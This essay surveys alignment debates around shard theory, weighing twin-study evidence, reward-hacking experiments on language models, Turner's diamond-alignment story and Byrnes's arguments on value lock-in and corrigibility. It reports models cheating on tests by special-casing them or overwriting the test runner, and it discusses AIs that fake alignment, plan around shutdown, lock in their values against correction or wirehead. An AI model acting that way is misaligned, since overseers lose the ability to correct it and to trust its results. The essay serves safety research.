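Geoffrey Miller's critique of shard theory relies on studies of twins. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait across a population that is associated with genetic differences. Miller cites a 2015 meta-analysis that covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. Average heritability was 49%, and growing up in the same family typically had a negligible effect. He puts the heritability of political values at about 40%, and says moral and religious values are heritable too. He thinks this contradicts shard theory's premise that the fine wiring of the cortex starts out random. Heritability also tends to rise with age, whereas he takes shard theory to imply that genes shape the brain mostly before birth.

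Turner answered that a trait can be heritable without being hardcoded. Mathematical ability is heritable, but he doubts that evolution built mathematics into the brain. Genes might instead affect how well certain regions learn or how their neurons first connect. He also said that shard theory allows reward circuitry to differ between people or change with age.

Byrnes accepts the twin evidence and thinks his account predicts it. In his account, people's genes give them somewhat different reward functions, and over the years they find ways of living that suit those rewards, so heritability should rise with age. He imagines Alice, whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but who never hears them in her sheltered childhood. By adulthood she has met more people and read more, so she has probably come across those ideas and come to like them.

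The same account explains why parents have little lasting influence. A child who enjoys defiant thoughts might be rewarded for them 3,000 times a day, at the moment of each thought. Parents can praise the child only a few times a day and can't see what the child is thinking. The child may not enjoy the praise, either.

These findings count against the idea that upbringing fixes a person's values for life, but they are much less informative about the effects of accidents. If genes account for 49% of the variation and a shared home for almost none, about half comes from measurement error and experiences that siblings don't share, such as a chance friendship. Shard theorists could reasonably look among those experiences for early accidents whose effects compound.

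The twin evidence also covers a limited range of environments. Byrnes says identical twins have remarkably similar personalities even when they grow up in different families in the same country. But if Nelson Mandela had had an identical twin who spent his whole life among the Yanomami, an Amazonian people, Byrnes would expect the twin's goals to have been quite different from Mandela's. AI developers can choose training environments that differ far more than homes in one country do, so twin studies can't settle how much the order of training would matter for an AI.

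### Experiments on language models

With language models, researchers can control exactly what training rewards. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal and colleagues, with Turner as a mentor, asked whether a model could learn to cheat from honest answers alone. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail the wrong test, but a program could cheat by including a special case to pass it.

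The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated in 28% of its answers. They then sampled ten answers per problem, removed every cheating answer and kept 146 honest ones. They trained the model on these answers, including the written reasoning, but left out the instruction that had encouraged cheating.

The trained model cheated significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the instruction in the training data, cheating fell. The written reasoning probably explains much of the difference. Half of the honest answers mentioned the tests in their reasoning, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified a test as wrong. Without the instruction in the training data, the model was learning to think about passing tests without being asked.

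Among other OpenAI models, the same answers increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with. Every model still cheated more after training without the instruction than after training with it.

Turner counted this as a success for his view that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. He thought few others had expected a model's reasons for acting to affect how it generalises, though he added, "Perhaps Steve Byrnes is an exception." A commenter pointed out that the experiment varied the reasoning the model wrote down, while Turner's view concerns the computation inside the model. Training could make the same words more likely through a different computation.

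The result shows that rewarding the right outcomes doesn't fully determine what a model learns, but it leaves open whether the tendency to cheat would last. One reader expected that much longer training on the honest answers would push cheating below its original rate. Another proposed following the experiment with ordinary reinforcement learning that removed every cheating answer, which would better test the disagreement between Byrnes and shard theorists. If cheating faded once it was no longer rewarded, the result would favor Byrnes's account. If it persisted, early training would have had a lasting effect.

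Reward can change a model quickly when a loophole is easy to find. *Steering RL Training* describes an environment in which Qwen3-4B, a small open model, earned reward for solving programming problems but could also earn it by overwriting the function that ran the tests. Nobody told the model to cheat this way, but it learned to in every observed run, within about 80 to 100 training steps, and did so 79% of the time in the evaluation. Any inclination it had toward honest solutions did little to prevent the cheating, much as the preference for activity A reversed after a single try of B.

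*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) examines whether training a model on documents beforehand can limit emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to cheat on a narrow task also starts to behave badly elsewhere. The researchers trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. This approach is meant to make a model treat cheating on tests as harmless and keep behaving well in other situations.

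They then used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs directly into its code. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. This is only indirect evidence about whether values last, because the researchers had tried to instil a belief about cheating rather than a concern for people. But it is a reason to doubt that what a model learns from documents will control how later rewards change it.

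### Are language models the right evidence?

Pope thinks experiments like these can reveal a lot about future AI. On AXRP, he discussed shard theory as an account of what AI training and human learning have in common. In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", he and the researcher Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They argued that most children become reasonably kind even though parents and society have only crude tools for shaping them. They also argued that developers have much finer control over AI, since developers can inspect and change every weight in a network, choose all its inputs, and reset it to repeat an experiment.

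Pope and Belrose also expected training to remove secret plots. They thought gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, would turn the circuitry behind a plan to kill people into something that improved performance.

Byrnes replied that when adults are kind, it is mostly because of evolution. He thought it almost as absurd to say that society shapes children into kind people as to say that it gives them four-chambered hearts. He also disputed the comparison between innate drives and the rewards used to train chatbots. Those rewards capture adults' preferences, such as which jokes they find funny, whereas the innate drive behind laughter probably involves hormones and poorly understood signals in the hypothalamus.

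Byrnes's main objection was that evidence about language models may not apply to brain-like AGI. A language model learns to predict text written by people and then produces the text it predicts, so it imitates people without needing any desire to do so. A person listening to someone speak can predict the next sound, but that prediction doesn't make the listener say it. In his view, people imitate others only when past rewards have made them want to. A brain-like AGI would also keep its desires separate from its expectations, while a language model has no clear division between the two.

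Another difference is that a brain-like AGI would learn continuously, while a language model's weights stay the same as it works on a problem. If a brain-like AGI read a newspaper after developers ran safety tests on it, its weights would change, and the test results might no longer apply.

Byrnes found many of Pope and Belrose's optimistic arguments plausible for future AI trained in much the same way as today's language models. He also found many pessimistic arguments plausible, and he did not claim that language models are safe or unsafe. In a 2025 comment, he called today's language models "basically fine", mainly because they imitate people. He expected this protection to weaken even if developers kept the same basic design, because reinforcement learning would have more influence. He also thought competition would favor AIs that were more determined and more willing to bend rules. *Steering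 RL Training* fits his worry about reinforcement learning, although it involved a small model in an environment with an obvious loophole.

A recent mathematical result bears on how far imitation can explain what language models do. Byrnes argued in 2023 that when people think hard about a problem, what they learn in the first few minutes is essential to the next few. He thought this kind of learning might affect whether an AI can keep becoming more capable without new data from people. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI had settled the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomials that dates from 1939. No text written by people contained the answer, so the AI can't have copied it.

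According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that summer that the company's Astra model was not building new branches of mathematics. But models have improved since then, and the Jacobian result is enough to show that a language model can go beyond what people already know. This makes it harder to dismiss such models as a poor guide to more capable AI.

The result doesn't remove the other differences Byrnes describes, since we can't tell from a proof whether a model's desires are separate from its expectations or would change with years of further reward. It may also strengthen one of his worries. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve models' mathematical reasoning, and the more of the new ability comes from this training, the less they can rely on imitation of people to keep the models' behavior acceptable.

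## Would it be safer if an AI's early values became permanent?

If an agent can avoid changes to its desires, developers who give it good values early might be able to rely on it to keep them. Turner based a 2022 alignment proposal on this idea. Byrnes is more wary because he thinks an agent would protect bad values just as well, and that even good values may go wrong as the agent learns more about the world.

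### Turner's diamond story

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner describes how fairly ordinary training might produce an AI that makes many diamonds. Diamonds are much simpler than human values, so he could ask whether a goal survives training without first deciding what people want. The AI in the story kills everyone, but Turner still counts the story as a success because the AI still values diamonds.

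In the story, developers get the AI to care about diamonds early in training. They preserve that desire until the AI understands its own training well enough to manage value drift, the gradual change of its values. From then on, the AI itself protects the desire.

The AI starts as a large model that has already learned about the world and practised imitating people, some of whom walk toward diamonds, so it has a concept of a diamond before the rewards begin. Developers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects. Turner expects this to strengthen the diamond concept in particular, because few other concepts separate the rewarded cases from the penalised ones. The AI doesn't yet know that it is in training, so it can't be approaching diamonds just to stop developers from changing some other goal.

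The tasks then get harder, from walking up to a diamond to winning simulated chess games and solving mazes, but each still ends near a diamond. Shards for power, games, reward and human approval also form. Turner expects the diamond shard to become the strongest because diamonds are present at every reward. Once the AI can predict how further training would change it, it protects its interest in diamonds and can restore an earlier copy of itself if that interest starts to fade. Finally, the AI resolves the conflicts between its shards in what Turner calls a "values handshake" and rewrites itself to pursue the result consistently.

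Turner says he made up many of the details, and he lists several unsolved problems. For instance, if an AI that thought it was a robot discovered that it was running on a server farm, it is unclear what being "near" a diamond would then mean to it. He considers these normal research problems, and easier than designing a reward function that a superintelligent AI can't exploit. He expects the story to be harder to tell for human values.

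A commenter noted that the story relies heavily on path dependence. They expected the order of training to matter less in a very large network, because each update changes the weights only slightly, but added that large networks usually train on more data, which might cancel this effect. It also seemed "too good to be true" to them that the ways real training falls short of ideal learning would be exactly what alignment needs. Turner replied that this was no reason for the plan to fail, and that some people may have the same useful properties because of how their brains learn.

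### Would the desire for diamonds survive reflection?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, doubted that the desire for diamonds would survive. An AI has to think well to win at chess, so the rewards would also strengthen goals such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently. The diamond shard itself might be a mixture of desires close to the intended one, such as a liking for glitter or for stones cut in a certain style.

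Soares was especially concerned about what would happen when the AI noticed conflicts among its goals. Most people couldn't bring themselves to murder a hundred thousand people one by one, but a person can kill that many with a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency could decide to care more about distant people, or less about people nearby. A person may also greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only faint unease about it, but decide on reflection that the unease was right. So an AI's strongest desire during training may not be the one that lasts.

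Turner answered that an agent whose decisions depend mostly on diamonds would reject any new set of values that led to fewer diamonds. He also thought the rival-group example was a special case, because enjoying mockery and caring about people directly oppose each other. A desire to make diamonds and a desire to make staples compete only for energy and materials, so an agent could keep both and split its resources between them. He agreed that reflection could be sensitive to small differences, and wanted a mathematical theory of how coalitions of values form.

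His answer works only if the diamond shard is in control when the AI starts to reflect. Another commenter suspected that shards for doing science or seeking power would have more influence at that point, because they would be more closely tied to the planning the AI uses to reflect. The AI might then treat its desire for diamonds as a person treats an urge to eat ice cream whenever they see it. Turner's curriculum is meant to prevent this by putting a diamond at the end of every task, but each reward can also strengthen the skills and habits the AI used to reach the diamond.

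### Handing over control

In Turner's story, the AI protects the desire its developers wanted it to have. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes lists deceptive alignment as one of the bad cases. There, an AI with bad goals behaves well during training so that developers won't correct those goals.

Developers currently deal with bad goals by trial and error. For example, an AI playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners scored points by spinning in circles. Its developers could switch it off, change the reward and train it again. In *The technical alignment problem* (2026), Byrnes argues that this method will fail once an AI can plan around its programmers. If it expects them to shut it down for pursuing a certain goal, it will prepare for the shutdown, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed will pack a lunch.

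Byrnes therefore thinks developers must manage a "terrifying handoff" between two reasons for believing an AI is safe. Early in training, its desires are random, so it has no wish to be correctable, but it isn't competent enough to interfere with its own training. Once it is competent enough, it needs to be corrigible, which means wanting people to stay informed, in control and able to turn it off. The AI has to become corrigible before it can resist correction. He leaves out a third possibility, that developers could make interference impossible even for a highly intelligent AI, because he considers it unrealistic.

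Turner's story contains a similar handoff, but his AI ends up protecting diamonds and has no wish for people to correct it. If the developers had accidentally taught it to love glitter, its skill at preventing value drift would make their mistake permanent. A corrigible AI would let them fix such mistakes, but corrigibility is also a desire that they would have to instil in time.

### Why developers can't just stop the updates early

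Developers could also stop updating an AI's desires. Byrnes describes this as a choice between over-sculpting and under-sculpting. Over-sculpting means updating the desires until they fit the reward function too closely, which leads to specification gaming. Under-sculpting means stopping the updates too soon, which leaves the AI with desires that may be wrong in other ways.

An AI's desires could fit its reward function too well. Researchers often divide alignment into two parts. Outer alignment means that the reward function matches the designers' intentions, and inner alignment means that the value function accurately predicts reward. *The technical alignment problem* describes a paradox in this division. If the value function predicted reward perfectly, the AI would find a plan to hack into the Steering Subsystem and set the reward to infinity very appealing, and would carry it out, because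 the plan really would produce enormous reward. If the value function gave the plan a low score, the AI would be safer, but it would count as inner misaligned because the prediction would be wrong.

Byrnes judges each update by whether it brings the AI's desires closer to what its designers intended. An update that makes wireheading more appealing improves the AI's prediction of reward, but it is still bad, and developers need to prevent it.

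The simplest way to prevent such updates would be to set the learning rate to zero for all desires after a fixed time. Engineers training other networks use a similar method called early stopping. A network often learns the broad pattern in its data before it learns the random noise, so they try to stop training between the two. For this to work on desires, an AI would have to learn what its designers intended before it learned the loopholes.

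Byrnes doubts that making an AI's early values permanent would make it safer. He compares the desire not to be misleading with the desire not to get caught being misleading. The honest desire isn't obviously simpler, since both require the AI to keep track of what another person believes. But when the AI gets caught, the other person gets annoyed immediately. Byrnes is "pretty sure" that an AI would first learn the desire not to get caught. Its desire would then be wrong from the first update, so no point in training would be early enough to make its values permanent safely.

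One reader thought an AI was more likely to hide its deceptions to serve other goals than because it disliked getting caught in itself. Byrnes replied that both could happen, just as a runner might avoid stubbing a toe because an injury would spoil their marathon training or simply because it hurts. Early stopping would be no better at fixing the motive the reader described, since an AI with those other goals would still have a reason to deceive people.

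Another reader suggested that developers should worry less about a perfect reward function and more about an "alignment curriculum", teaching an AI much as people raise children. This is close to what shard theorists hope for. Byrnes agreed that the training environment matters, but he thinks no environment can make up for a bad reward function. He also thinks every reward function in the research literature so far is of this kind. An AGI that keeps learning will also end up in the real world, where its developers can't control what it learns.

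### When an AI's concepts change

Byrnes sees two main dangers in under-sculpting and tentatively ranks path dependence as the minor one. If updates continue for long enough, people can at least examine the reward function and ask which strategies would score highly. Stopping partway makes the result depend on which desires came first, and perhaps even on the random seed, though Byrnes thinks people could still make some guesses about it. He thinks the problem applies mainly when an AGI locks in its own desires, and less when developers choose which desire to preserve.

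In Byrnes's 2023 "plan for mediocre alignment", developers would choose the desire. They would find a concept such as human flourishing in the AI's world model, then edit the value function to make it an extremely strong desire. They could then turn off all further updates to the AI's desires or, more realistically, let other desires change while ensuring that this one never faded and no other became comparably strong. Byrnes thinks such an AI could still be very capable, because it could plan without acquiring new desires, although it might be slower to form useful habits.

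The plan is vulnerable to the danger Byrnes considers major, which is concept extrapolation. An agent extrapolates when it applies a learned concept to situations unlike any it has met. The AI's concept of human flourishing is a loose bundle of associations that change as it learns, so the meaning of its desire for human flourishing could change even if the strength of that desire never did.

New situations can also bring an AI's learned associations into conflict. Byrnes asks whether a helpful, corrigible AI should talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. Some of the ideas connected with helpfulness are reasons to do so, and others are reasons not to. A person would consider the case from several angles, draw on their social instincts and reach a view. An AI without those instincts might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might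 also replace its old concept with new ones that it has no feelings about, and become indifferent to people. The failure could come late, as in *The technical alignment problem*, where Byrnes imagines an AI that is scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book, decides that everything has a mind and stops valuing people more than rocks.

Byrnes thinks people underestimate this danger because "flourishing" partly just means "good". When people judge whether a strange future would count as human flourishing, they draw on all their moral feelings, so the concept seems to extend easily to new cases. An AI that had learned only the concept couldn't draw on those feelings.

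A reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* was more optimistic, pointing out that models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar situations. These models get their moral intuitions from human writing and from later training on Anthropic's written principles, and the reader thought those intuitions might work much like social instincts. Byrnes had anticipated part of this argument. Many strange scenarios aren't new to a language model, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. A truly new situation would be more like today's world to an ancient Egyptian.

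The reader used the Egyptian example against Byrnes, pointing out that people today are very bad at worshipping the sun god Ra, so an ancient Egyptian might think that humans had extrapolated their values badly. This is a strong reply because people may not meet the standard that Byrnes expects an AI to miss. Byrnes said he might have been missing something and thinking about the apparent ease of extrapolation "kinda wrong". In the comments on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, a reader makes another optimistic argument, that human values are simpler than researchers once thought and hold up better in new situations.

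Researchers also disagree about how bad a failure would be. Some expect human extinction, while others expect philosophical mistakes or a future that is good but not as good as it could have been. Byrnes leans toward expecting a blatant failure, because he thinks most common-sense ideas about what is good depend on confused concepts that won't survive a better understanding of the world. He calls this "a vibe" without much of a precise argument behind it, but it is part of why he has become more pessimistic about his 2023 plan.

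Developers could avoid the problem by giving the AI a precise concept to care about. Byrnes says research on this approach isn't obviously doomed, but he knows of no suitable concept. It would have to stay precise in every future the AI could create, be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and help protect the world from other dangerous AIs. The concept of a diamond is fairly precise, but it fails the safety requirement in Turner's story.

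### Sympathy, pride and the far future

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes looks for a reward function that could keep shaping an AI's desires without ruining them. He starts with two human drives. Sympathy Reward makes us feel good when we think a friend is happy and bad when we think they are suffering. Approval Reward makes us feel good when people we admire think well of us. In his account, the second drive can develop into pride in being honest or helpful, even when nobody is watching.

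A powerful AI motivated by sympathy alone could be disastrous, because it might maximise pleasure by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. Byrnes hopes that pride in honesty, helpfulness and respect for people's wishes would prevent this, but he worries that the AI's goals for the far future would eventually displace these virtues. Suppose an AI wants a future with as much pleasure as possible and also wants to follow social norms. It could gradually change the norms until they permitted that future, perhaps without ever breaking one.

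Byrnes argues both sides in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist thinks virtues are more slippery than a goal for the future, especially when they depend on human opinions that an AI can manipulate. The optimist replies that virtues needn't be short-sighted, since an AI that took pride in respecting people could notice that it was slowly changing their values, and stop. The optimist also argues that very strong sympathy would overwhelm everything else and very weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should be useful without taking over. Byrnes concludes that the problem is possible but not inevitable, and that developers would have to find the right balance. The argument about strength gives them little help, because it doesn't identify the right strength or show that any one strength would keep working as the AI became more powerful.

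An AI with Approval Reward could also learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest. So Byrnes would also give the AI a strong dislike of confusion, which he hopes would grow into pride in finding and sharing the truth. People could then ask this "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" how to protect the world from more dangerous AIs. This is his favorite plan, though he adds, "I hate it and expect it to fail".

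In the notes, Byrnes also corrects his earlier account of the Omega story, in which he refuses to destroy a planet of aliens. In 2025, he associated kindness with pausing some updates. He now says that pausing updates alone leads to things like phobias and risk aversion. Kindness in the story depends on his reward function responding to the right thing, his belief about whether the aliens are happy. Making an AI's values permanent would therefore not make them kind.

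Byrnes still finds both options hard to accept. Locking in a value such as "torture is bad" prevents moral growth, and the resulting AI may break when technology or understanding changes. But if developers don't lock values in, they can't predict what the AI will eventually want. He notes that humanity would face the same dilemma without AI. If forced to choose, he would mostly let values keep changing, as people do now, and trust the AI to use foresight to preserve the values that matter to it. Turner's diamond story also ends with the AI doing this.
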